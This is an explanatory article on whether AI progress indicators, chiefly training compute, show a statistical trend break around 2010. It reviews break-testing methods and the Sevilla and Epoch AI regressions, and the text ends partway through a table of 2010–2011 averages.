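# Statistical evidence for a structural break in AI progress indicators around 2010

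## The question, the eras and the indicators

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series of measurements, and it appears in the data as a change in the trend line. Several researchers have argued that artificial intelligence went through such a break around 2010, when deep learning began to take over the field. Their clearest evidence is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a model's final training run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates this number for 123 well-known systems published since 1952. In these estimates, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every 6 months afterwards. The paper divides the record into a pre-deep-learning era, a deep learning era and, from late 2015, a large-scale era of very big corporate models.

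That finding concerns one ingredient of AI. The wider claim that the trend in AI progress changed also involves the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms, systems' test scores, and the money and labour devoted to the field. These measures may not have moved together, and for several, nobody kept records for long enough before 2010 to tell.

### Deep learning and its starting date

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program built from simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a more abstract representation, so a network for photographs may detect edges in its early layers and whole objects in its later ones. During training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's error, and the weights then shift slightly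 to reduce it.

Backpropagation was already well known in the 1980s, so many histories date the deep learning era from a later result, the victory of a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition contest of September 2012.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010. They point out that networks as large as AlexNet existed in the early 2000s and networks about as deep by 2010, and that researchers were training image networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, as early as 2006. Deep networks also beat the previous best results on handwritten digits in 2010. In speech recognition, specialists came round to deep learning at some point between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won anything. The authors admit that the date is open to debate, and their own summary, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022),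 places the start somewhere between 2010 and 2012. (Epoch AI is a research group that compiles data on AI development.)

The choice between 2010 and 2012 hardly matters for training compute, because the fitted growth rates are nearly the same with either year. It matters a lot for series that begin in 2010 or 2012, since those two years may be the only data they have from before the break. The argument for 2010 came from the history of the field, so the date is a hypothesis about the data, and a search for the best-fitting breakpoint could return a different year.

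### Growth on a logarithmic scale

TIME reports that an early neural network with 1,000 artificial neurons took around 700,000 operations to train, while OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion, about 30 billion billion times as many. Charts of training compute therefore need a logarithmic scale, because on a linear chart that included GPT-4, every model from before 2020 would appear close to zero.

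On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Steady exponential growth then becomes a straight line:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t

Here C is training compute, t is time in years, a is the starting level, and b is the slope, which is growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, or OOM per year. Compute grows by a factor of 10 to the power b each year, and its doubling time in years is 0.301 divided by b, since 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. A 6-month doubling time is therefore a factor of 4 a year, or 0.6 OOM per year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the growth of compute for frontier language models since 2020 as 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 OOM per year.

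Sevilla and colleagues estimate that compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010, or grew by about 0.17 OOM per year. At that pace compute grows 50-fold in a decade, compared with about a million-fold if it doubles every 6 months. The paper rounds the older slope to 0.2 OOM per year, which on its own would imply a doubling every 18 months, and its text gives 18 months in one place and 20 in another. These discrepancies don't undermine the contrast with the later period, because the 95% interval for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months for the older period and 4 to 9 months for the later one.

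Economists usually work with natural logarithms instead. Nordhaus, in *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing* (2007), warns that a logarithmic growth rate of 0.693 is the same as growth of 100 percent a year. In that study, the cost of computing fell at a logarithmic rate of 74 percent a year in the decade from 1985. This is 0.32 OOM per year in the units used for AI, or a fall of slightly more than half each year.

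### Slope breaks, level shifts and smooth acceleration

A trend can change in more than one way. The invented series below all start at 1 in 2006 and double over the first two years.

| | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Slope break in 2010 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Level shift just after 2010 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 80 | 160 |
| Smooth acceleration | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |

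In a slope break, the growth rate changes at some date but the level does not jump. The example series in the table doubles every two years until 2010 and every six months from then on. On a log scale, the line bends but stays connected. In a level shift, the series jumps once, here to ten times its old path, and then resumes doubling every two years. The line breaks into two parallel pieces. Smooth acceleration has no break date. The two-year growth factor in the last row rises from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, and the line curves upwards throughout.

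The rows for the slope break and the smooth acceleration differ in only one cell, by a factor of two. Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their compute estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two. An error of that size could hide the whole difference between the rows, so distinguishing a slope break from a smooth acceleration takes many observations close to the supposed date. Sevilla and colleagues' fit for 1952 to 2009 uses 19 models, about one for every three years. Showing that compute grew faster after 2010 is therefore much easier than showing that the change happened in 2010.

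They do report that they saw no noticeable jump in the transition, which counts against a level shift. Computer chess did have a jump, in 2008. *Performance trends in AI* (2017) plots the Elo ratings of the best chess programs, a scale on which a fixed gap corresponds to fixed odds of winning. Progress is otherwise roughly linear, and the paper links the 2008 jump to a jump in hardware. The top program, Rybka, searched through possible moves and used no deep learning. An analyst who tests carelessly for a break "around 2010" could pick up that jump and attribute it to the wrong cause.

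Averaging can also make progress that came in steps look steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains in language models, at 2023 levels of compute, to a single change, the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer. A straight line through such a record still describes the average pace well enough.

### Inputs, capabilities and the reach of the data

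The available indicators fall into two groups. Input series measure what goes into AI, such as compute, hardware, money and people. Capability series measure what finished systems can do, usually as benchmark scores or ratings. A break in an input series is evidence that people began to put more into AI, but it doesn't show that capabilities began to improve faster, since each further gain in performance may require more input than the last.

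Some of the inputs overlap. The compute in a training run depends on how much a developer spends and how much computing a dollar buys. On a log scale, the growth rates of spending and hardware price-performance therefore roughly add up to the growth rate of compute, as long as training runs do not also get longer. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010 and attributes most of that growth to increased spending. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) reports that since 2010 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) have doubled about every year and training data about every nine to ten months, and explains that data, parameters and compute have to grow together. Breaks in all three of these series would therefore largely be the same evidence.

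For hardware, Nordhaus linked machines from mechanical calculators to modern computers in one price series. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extended the approach to later processors. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 graphics chips.

Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, falls between the groups because it helps produce capabilities but researchers can measure it only through them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) took AlexNet's accuracy as the fixed level and found that seven years later a network could reach it with 44 times less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved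 about every 8 months. Neither rate can show acceleration around 2010, because there is no earlier rate on the same measure to compare it with. Grace's 2013 study for the institute MIRI, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found mostly incremental improvement in older algorithms, in domains including chess and Go programs, factoring and physics simulation. Those tasks are too different from the later ones to combine the data into one series.

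Benchmarks have a similar weakness. Most saturate within a few years or even months, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out, so one test rarely covers the periods both before and after a supposed break. That paper places many benchmarks on a common scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, but the tests are recent.

| Series | Kind | Compiled by | Years covered | Can it be tested at 2010? |
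|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Input | Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2022 | Yes, with few early models |
| Cost of computing | Input | Nordhaus | 1850–2006 | No, it ends too early |
| Processor price and performance | Input | Coyle and Hampton | About 2000–2022 | Yes |
| GPU price-performance | Input | Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | Barely |
| Algorithmic efficiency, images | Between | *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 2012–2019 | No |
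| Algorithmic efficiency, language | Between | Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | No |
| Chess ratings | Capability | Chess associations | 1980s onwards | Yes |
| ECI | Capability | Epoch AI | Recent models | No |
| Private investment in AI | Input | Various | Early 2010s onwards in common totals | Mostly no |
| Research papers | Input | Various | Decades before 2010 | Yes |
| Researchers | Input | Various | Depends on the definition | In part |

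The last three rows are the least settled. Papers are dated and kept in bibliographic databases, so researchers can count them as far back as they like, provided that the definition of an AI paper stays the same. Records of investment deals and job titles are patchier. Even a series that is long enough may not have been tested properly for a break around 2010. Coyle and Hampton, for instance, fixed the breakpoints of their fit at 2005 and 2015, so the fit would spread a change in trend at 2010 over the whole segment between those years.

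### Why forecasters need the answer

Forecasters who extrapolate from the historical record must decide how much of it to use, and a real break around 2010 is a reason to give the years since then more weight than the decades before. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows how this choice affects a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and as cheaply. The method treats each year of research without AGI as a failed trial, but counts only failures after a "regime start-time", because earlier ones are very weak evidence about later chances. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 100, Davidson's preferred rule puts the chance after n failed years at 1 in (100 + n) for the next year. As of the end of 2020, the probability that AGI arrives by 2036 is 8.9% if the count starts in 1956, 12%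 if it starts in 2000 and about 13% if it starts in 2010. The effect is modest, and it nearly vanishes if the first-year chance was 1 in 1,000. It is larger in Davidson's alternative version, where a trial is a fixed percentage increase in compute, because a 6-month doubling time gives about three and a half times as many trials per year as a 21-month one. A forecaster who doubts that the break was clean can give the slower period less weight without discarding it. Davidson does this for the distant past by weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, so that the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials.

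## How a trend break is detected and dated

An analyst tests for a break by fitting the data with an unbroken trend and with a broken one, then checking whether the broken trend fits better by more than chance would explain. Economists developed most of the methods, largely to learn when growth in output or productivity had changed. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, identifies three major innovations from the preceding fifteen years: tests for a break whose date is unknown, estimates of that date, and tests that distinguish a broken trend from a random walk, a series in which every shock has a permanent effect.

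### Fitting one line and two

The analyst first takes the base-10 logarithm of each value, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. Taking logarithms also gives equal proportional errors the same size, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two is off by 0.3 on the log scale whether the model dates from 1990 or 2020. Elo ratings do not need this step.

The analyst then fits one straight line by least squares. This method chooses the line with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Next comes a fit with two segments that meet or part at a date T. With y for the logged series and t for time, the two versions are:

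Separate segments: y = a₁ + b₁·t up to T, and y = a₂ + b₂·t after T

Joined segments: y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − T)

The joined version describes a slope break, because its last term is zero until T and then changes the slope by d. The separate version has four coefficients instead of three and also allows the series to jump at T. Either version fits at least as well as a single line, because it can reproduce that line by giving both segments the same coefficients. The analyst therefore cannot treat a smaller RSS as evidence of a break without knowing how much it would have fallen by chance.

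Suppose a series has 20 points, and its residual sum of squares (RSS) is 8 when fitted with one line and 5 when fitted with two separate lines. If the series is measured in orders of magnitude, the typical error falls from 0.63 (a factor of 4.3) to 0.5 (a factor of 3.2).

### A date fixed in advance

Gregory Chow's test of 1960 applies when the analyst chose T before looking at the data. It compares the improvement in fit with the noise that remains:

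F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [RSS₂ / (n − 2k)]

RSS₁ is the residual sum of squares for the single line, RSS₂ is the same quantity for the two lines, n is the number of points, and k is the number of coefficients in each line, here 2. The numerator is the improvement per extra coefficient, (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5. The denominator is the remaining error per degree of freedom, 5/16 = 0.3125. F is therefore 4.8. If there were no break, and the errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large throughout, F would exceed 3.63 only 5% of the time and 4.8 about 2% of the time, so we reject the hypothesis of no break at the 5% level.

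The joined version adds only one coefficient and leaves 17 degrees of freedom. Its RSS cannot be lower than that of separate lines split at the same date. If its RSS were 5.5, F would be 2.5/(5.5/17), or 7.7, against a 5% critical value of 4.45. Casini and Perron (2018) note in their survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that correct restrictions of this kind make tests more powerful. The gain comes from not estimating a jump that never happened. If the series did jump, the joined fit would attribute part of the jump to a change in slope.

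The Chow test's usual threshold assumes that the break date was chosen without looking at the data. Economists once treated the 1974 oil shock as a known break date, but they identified it as a break because output had visibly slowed afterwards. A milder version of this objection applies to 2010. The case for that date rests on the history of deep learning, but the people who proposed it had also seen the compute data. That makes the Chow threshold too lenient, by an amount that nobody can calculate.

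### A date picked from the data

When the date is unknown, which is the usual situation in practice according to *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021), the analyst can compute F at every possible date and keep the largest value. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960. In symbols:

sup F = the maximum of F(T) over all allowed dates T

The largest of many F values tends to be bigger than a single F value, so 3.63 is too low a threshold for it. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be more than half. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

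The correct critical value for a searched date remained unknown for three decades. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains that standard theory fails because T, the break date, has no true value if there is no break. Andrews derived the correct distribution and simulated its critical values. A more precise table in a later correction (Andrews, 2003) gives 11.72 at the 5% level for two coefficients when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample. The table is for a statistic equal to k times F, and k is 2 here, so the critical value for F is 5.86. At the 10% level it is 5.00. If the example's 4.8 was the largest F the search found, it falls short of both, so the test detects a break only if the date was named beforehand.

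Even 5.86 is only a rough guide for a trend. Andrews's theory assumes that the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that their behaviour does not change over time, but the explanatory variable in a trend line is time itself, which always increases. Trending series therefore need different tables of critical values. Vogelsang extended Andrews's method to trending data and random walks in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (1997). Perron and Yabu constructed a test that works about equally well whether the noise is stationary or integrated (as in a random walk) in *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* (2009).

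Analysts exclude break dates near the ends of the sample, which is called trimming, because a line can fit almost any two or three points. Hansen (2012), in the lecture *Structural Breaks*, recommends trimming 15% at each end, which leaves at least three points on either side of the break in a sample of 20. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) uses 10% and finds that the choice makes little difference unless the estimated break is close to the edge of the permitted range. This exception matters for AI because Sevilla and colleagues' fit for the years before 2010 uses 19 of the 123 models in the dataset, or about 15%, which puts a break in 2010 almost exactly at the edge of the range that a search with standard trimming would consider.

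### Dating the break and counting breaks

The date with the largest F is also the date at which fitting two segments gives the smallest RSS, so the same search tests for a break and dates it. Hansen advises plotting RSS against every candidate date. A sharp V in the plot points to a strong single break, while a curve that is nearly flat around its minimum means that many dates fit almost as well as the best one.

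A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty about a break's date in years, but its width depends heavily on the method. In Hansen's example, an equation for forecasting US GDP had its best-fitting break at the end of 1980. Jushan Bai's method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. A more conservative method by Elliott and Müller gave one from 1981 to 2011, which runs to the end of the data and excludes the best estimate. The variance of GDP had a much clearer break in 1983, for which Bai's interval was half a year long and Elliott and Müller's was thirteen years. Casini and Perron report that Bai's intervals are too narrow when breaks are small, and that Elliott and Müller's contain the true date about as often as they should but can be very wide. Either method could reliably distinguish a break in 2010 from one in 2012 only if the break were very sharp.

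Some series may have several breaks. The Bai-Perron method, which Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998, looks for the set of dates that makes the total RSS smallest:

(T̂₁, …, T̂ₘ) = the dates that minimise RSS(T₁, …, Tₘ)

Trying every combination of breaks soon becomes impractical. A series of 123 points allows nearly 300,000 ways to place three breaks, before any trimming. But it contains only 7,626 possible segments, and the RSS of each is the same wherever the other breaks fall, so the computer needs to fit each segment only once. It then finds the best single break for every stretch that begins at the first point, uses those results to find the best pair of breaks, and so on. This shortcut works only if the segments are fitted separately. If they have to join, each fit depends on the neighbouring segments, and the analyst needs a slower iterative procedure.

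To decide how many breaks there are, Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which takes the largest statistic over both the dates and the number of breaks, usually up to five. If that test finds a break, the analyst tests whether one more would significantly improve the fit, and repeats this until it would not. Starting with a single-break test is risky because it can miss the breaks in a series that speeds up for a while and then returns to its old pace. In many kinds of regression, a search for one break at a time will first find a date close to one of the true breaks if the sample is large, but Casini and Perron cite a proof by Yang that this is not true for breaks in a linear trend.

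### BIC, cross-validation and the bootstrap

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares models without a significance threshold. For least-squares fits it is:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln(n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and p is the number of parameters. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second adds a fixed amount for each parameter, about 3.0 when n is 20. The preferred model is the one with the lowest score. The table gives the scores for models fitted to the same 20 points, including the joined fit, which has an RSS of 5.5.

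| Model | RSS | Parameters | BIC | Advantage over one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 8 | 2 | −12.3 | – |
| Two separate lines, date free of charge | 5 | 4 | −15.7 | 3.4 |
| Two separate lines, date counted | 5 | 5 | −12.7 | 0.4 |
| Joined lines, date free of charge | 5.5 | 3 | −16.8 | 4.5 |
| Joined lines, date counted | 5.5 | 4 | −13.8 | 1.5 |

If the two models were equally plausible beforehand, a BIC advantage of 3.4 corresponds to odds of roughly 5.5 to 1 in favour of the break. An advantage of 0.4 corresponds to odds of about 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence. The two figures differ only in whether the break date counts as a parameter. It should count if the analyst searched for it, and a published BIC means little without a statement of how the parameters were counted. Statisticians have not settled on a penalty for a break date, and some have designed criteria especially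 for break problems. In simulations that Casini and Perron cite, repeated testing for one more break estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

Cross-validation tests a model on data it was not fitted to. The analyst hides part of the data, fits each model to the rest, measures the prediction errors on the hidden part, and repeats this with other parts hidden. An unnecessary break tends to make these predictions worse because its extra coefficients fit noise. If the hidden points in a time series are chosen at random, the model has usually been fitted to data from just before and just after each gap, so this tests how well it fills gaps. Hiding the latest years tests how well it forecasts, which is harder and is often what the reader wants to know.

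The bootstrap replaces tables of critical values with simulation. In the version that Hansen recommends, the analyst keeps the explanatory variables and replaces the outcomes with random noise that contains no break, scaled to match the real residuals. The analyst records the largest test statistic in the artificial data and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial runs whose statistics equal or exceed the real one. For the GDP equation, the standard table gave a p-value of 0.008, apparently strong evidence of a break, but the bootstrap gave 0.106. Hansen concludes that tests based on the largest F-statistic find far too many breaks in small samples. This version of the bootstrap is only a partial solution because it assumes that errors in successive periods are unrelated.

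A recent AI benchmark shows a similar gap. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models released since 2023 design machine-learning experiments, and searched for a break at each model's release date. The models' final scores relative to human experts gave a largest F of 7.2, well above 5.86. But with fewer than 20 models in the fit, the bootstrap p-value was 0.12, and the paper kept a single trend. A second measure from the same runs, the amount of computing a model needs to match the experts, had a significant break in December 2025.

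The bootstrap can also show how uncertain a break's date is. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time. In the second measure, it fell on the same release date in 48% of the samples and mostly on nearby releases in the others. The estimated doubling time after the break was 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Holding the break date fixed would have narrowed the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, understating the uncertainty.

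### What misleads the tests on AI data

Most of these methods work best when the underlying trends are linear and the errors are independent with constant variance. AI series depart from these conditions in several ways, most of which make false detections more likely.

Autocorrelation means that neighbouring errors resemble each other. A laboratory that trains one unusually large model will probably train another, so a series can stay above its trend for years and look as if its slope had changed. If each error includes half of the previous one, 20 points give about as much information about a trend as seven independent ones. Allowing for this would cut the F of 4.8 to about 1.6, far below any threshold. Casini and Perron warn that even tests with standard corrections can detect too many breaks when autocorrelation is strong.

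A random walk is the extreme case. If log compute grows each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the next year's growth starts from the resulting level, the path will wander, and stretches of it will look like straight segments with different slopes even though the process has not changed. Conversely, Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that standard tests often mistake a steady trend with one break for a random walk. The analyst therefore needs to know about the noise to choose a test for the break, and about the break to identify the noise. Perron and Yabu's test avoids this circularity, and *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change* (Harvey and Leybourne, 2013) addresses the same problem for estimates of the date. Random-walk behaviour is more plausible for a series of the largest models, where each budget builds on the last, than for a broad collection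 of models by unrelated groups.

Many AI charts show only record-breaking systems. A record can never fall, and one outlier may hold it for a long time, so the chart stays flat until other systems catch up. The record also depends on how many systems compete. The largest of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 lies 2.5 above. If the number of models released each year grew from 10 to 100, the record would therefore rise by about one standard deviation with no change in the typical model. The number of published AI systems grew after 2010, so a series of records may steepen then even if the typical system improved no faster.

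Having few, unevenly spaced points causes other problems. A regression can handle irregular dates, but the usual corrections for autocorrelation assume regular intervals, and in the compute data consecutive models may be a week or five years apart. When there are few early systems, one or two of them largely determine the slope before the break, so adding or removing one can change the result. The spread may also change, for instance when companies with large budgets join a field of university groups. Hansen points out that the F test assumes a constant spread and prefers the related Wald test, which can do without this assumption. Tests on small samples can also miss real breaks, so finding no break in 20 points is weak evidence that nothing changed.

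Smooth curves may be the most serious problem, because more data do not solve it when the break is compared only with a single straight line. For 20 evenly spaced points on a parabola, with no noise and no break, two separate lines that split in the middle remove 94% of the single line's RSS and give an F of 125. The test correctly rejects the straight line, but this is no reason to accept the break. A fair comparison is between the two lines and one smooth curve, using BIC or cross-validation. Here it would strongly favor the parabola, which fits the points exactly with three coefficients and no break date. Harvey, Leybourne and Xiao (2009) developed tests for trends that bend gradually, for either kind of noise.

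Curves of different shapes often fit noisy data about equally well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to recent measurements of AI capability and compares them with an exponential trend. The two projections are similar until about July 2026 and diverge only afterwards. Raw benchmark scores can also mislead because they are limited to the range from 0 to 100%. If a system improves at a constant pace, its score will usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and a piecewise fit may place a break at each bend.

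### False alarms in simulated data

An analyst can measure how often a method gives a wrong answer by running it on artificial data with a known trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests a detector of sudden accelerations in AI capability this way. It simulates models whose true capability rises along a straight line with random noise, and benchmarks whose difficulty rises at the same rate. One typical setting has 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Using only the resulting scores, the paper estimates each model's capability, fits a trend with one breakpoint to the leading models, and estimates the breakpoint's date as part of the fit. The detector reports an acceleration if the slope after the breakpoint exceeds the slope before it by a set ratio.

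When no acceleration had occurred, the detector still flagged one in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. But even if it never missed a real acceleration, a false-alarm rate of 38% means that a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6. The paper describes the method as ad hoc and recommends it for flagging cases for closer study. On real data, the detector found its best breakpoint in April 2024, with a slope ratio just under the threshold of two.

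The 38% figure applies to this detector and these simulated scores, and it does not carry over directly to the compute record, where the reported slopes differ by a factor of more than three. But any ratio of slopes ignores how uncertain each slope is, so a short, noisy segment can easily appear twice as steep as its neighbour. Epoch AI adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single breakpoint in the simulation, which would require other methods. For abrupt changes, an analyst can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold until only 5% of the simulated series without a break trigger the detector, but real breaks will then take longer to detect.

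## The change of slope in training compute around 2010

Three studies between 2018 and 2022 built up the evidence that training compute began to grow faster. The first, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), had no data from before 2012. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute used to train 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. They chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail for an estimate. On the best-fitting line, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew by about 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. They estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

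For comparison, the post cited Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. At that pace, compute would have grown only 7-fold. (The post originally assumed doubling every 18 months, which gave a 12-fold increase, as a quotation by AI Impacts shows.) This comparison couldn't show that growth in AI training compute had changed pace, because Moore's law describes chips, and the compute used to train earlier AI systems might have grown faster or slower than the chips did.

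In 2019, OpenAI filled in the earlier history with an addendum by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who added 10 papers from before 2012. The series now began with the perceptron, an early neural network, which they dated to 1959. Compute in these older systems doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law. The "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm and funding collapsed, had little effect on the trend. The series covers only systems that learn, so it leaves out expert systems, which attracted substantial investment in that period but had no training runs to measure.

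The addendum placed the change at about 2012, the year in which its older set of systems ended and its newer set began. It collected the two sets separately and estimated a growth rate for each, so it could hardly have placed the change in any other year. A change that began in 2010 would have affected only the last few systems in the older set.

### Estimating the compute behind a training run

Papers often omit training compute, so researchers estimate it in one of two ways. They can count the operations:

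Training compute = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each multiply-add. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, in which the network produces an output, and the backward pass, in which backpropagation calculates how to adjust the weights. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because each layer has to calculate one set of gradients for its weights and another for its inputs. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image for the forward pass and was trained for 90 epochs on 1.2 million images, so its training took just under 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

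The alternative is to work from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second. Chips run below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and the fraction of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation. OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation and again arrived at about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

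The two methods usually agree well, differing by no more than a factor of 1.7 in the few cases where Epoch AI applied both. Utilisation is still the main weakness of the hardware method. Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10%, while Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% in its own experiments on single GPUs. Sevilla and colleagues also sometimes had to guess the GPU from the year of publication. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its current database, therefore recommends counting operations where possible. Counting is often the only option for older papers, which may not describe their hardware.

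Estimates for early systems are also rougher. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, but only within a factor of ten for earlier ones. Even errors of this size could not have created the break, because the early record spans 57 years. If the estimates at one end of the line from 1952 to 2009 were ten times too high and those at the other end were correct, the slope would change by less than 0.02 OOM per year.

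None of these totals includes the trial runs that developers usually make before the final one, because papers seldom report them.

### The 2022 regressions

Sevilla and colleagues enlarged the dataset to 123 systems. To qualify, a paper had to describe a system that learns, report experiments and advance the state of the art. It also had to have more than 1,000 citations, be historically important, make a major improvement on earlier results or be used in a notable product. The team chose papers from 2020 onwards by judgement, because these had not had time to collect citations. Such rules favour large and recent models, which could bias the slopes.

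The analysis excluded a handful of systems that had used unusually little compute for their date. It then fitted separate straight lines to the logged compute before and after an assumed break, once at the start of 2010 and once at the start of 2012. The confidence intervals came from refitting each line to 1,000 bootstrap samples, with every compute estimate in each sample multiplied by a random number between ½ and 2. The intervals therefore allow for errors in the estimates as well as for the choice of systems.

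| Years | Models | Doubling time, months | 95% interval | Slope, OOM per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2–31.3 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6–25.0 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for. Moving the boundary from 2010 to 2012 shifts seven models from the later group to the earlier one, which shortens the earlier group's doubling time by less than two months and barely changes the later group's.

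The estimate of the later slope has also changed little as the dataset has grown. A 5.6-month doubling time means growth of 4.4 times a year. With three times as many estimates, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, and its regression on 428 notable models since 2010 gives 4.7 times a year.

### The size of the break

The two slopes in the 2010 version differ by about 0.48 OOM per year. If their intervals come from normal distributions, the standard errors are about 0.03 for the older slope and 0.04 for the newer one. If the two errors are also independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045. The gap is then roughly ten standard errors, or about eight with a split at 2012, whereas analysts usually treat two as significant.

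Correlation between neighbouring models would reduce these figures, but not enough to matter. If it cut the effective sample from 20 models to seven, as in the earlier autocorrelation example, the gap would still be about six standard errors.

The paper's main text gives a much wider interval for the later doubling time, 4 to 9 months, which would reduce the gap to about four standard errors. The paper attributes this interval to a fit covering 2010 to 2022 without the largest models. However, the reported line for that fit rises only from 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is five or six years of growth at the stated rate. The wider interval therefore probably comes from a fit that ended around 2015, and the narrower interval is the better guide to the whole period.

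The trend line for 1952 to 2009 ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Extending it at the same slope to the start of 2022 gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and AlexNet had already used more than 20 times that amount in 2012. The trend line for 2010 to 2022 ends at 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 3 million times higher than the extended old trend. Varying the old doubling time across its 95% interval gives ratios from roughly 600,000 to 12 million.

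None of these calculations tests the date of the break or its shape. The authors did not search for the best breakpoint, and a break in 2005 or 2014, or a smooth curve with no break, would also have produced different slopes on either side of 2010. Epoch AI acknowledged in 2024 that the contrast between the two periods might reflect smoothly accelerating growth.

The data since 2010 offer some evidence against a smooth acceleration, which would probably have continued. For notable models from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI compared a straight line on the log scale with a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate keeps rising. The straight line had the better BIC, though only by 2.7, and was preferred in 76% of bootstrap samples. This weakly supports the view that most of the acceleration was over soon after 2010, but it does not show how suddenly the acceleration began.

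### The transition between the two trends

Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable jump at the transition, and their fitted lines nearly meet when the data are split at 2010. The earlier line ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the later one starts at 1 × 10¹⁵, five times higher. This gap is small compared with the differences between individual models. The five systems from 2010 in Epoch AI's current table range from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

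A split at 2012 leaves a larger gap. The older line then ends at 3 × 10¹⁵ and the newer one starts at 1 × 10¹⁷, about 30 times higher. Averages calculated from Epoch AI's table suggest why:

| Year | Models in the table | Geometric mean of training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2011 | 5 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
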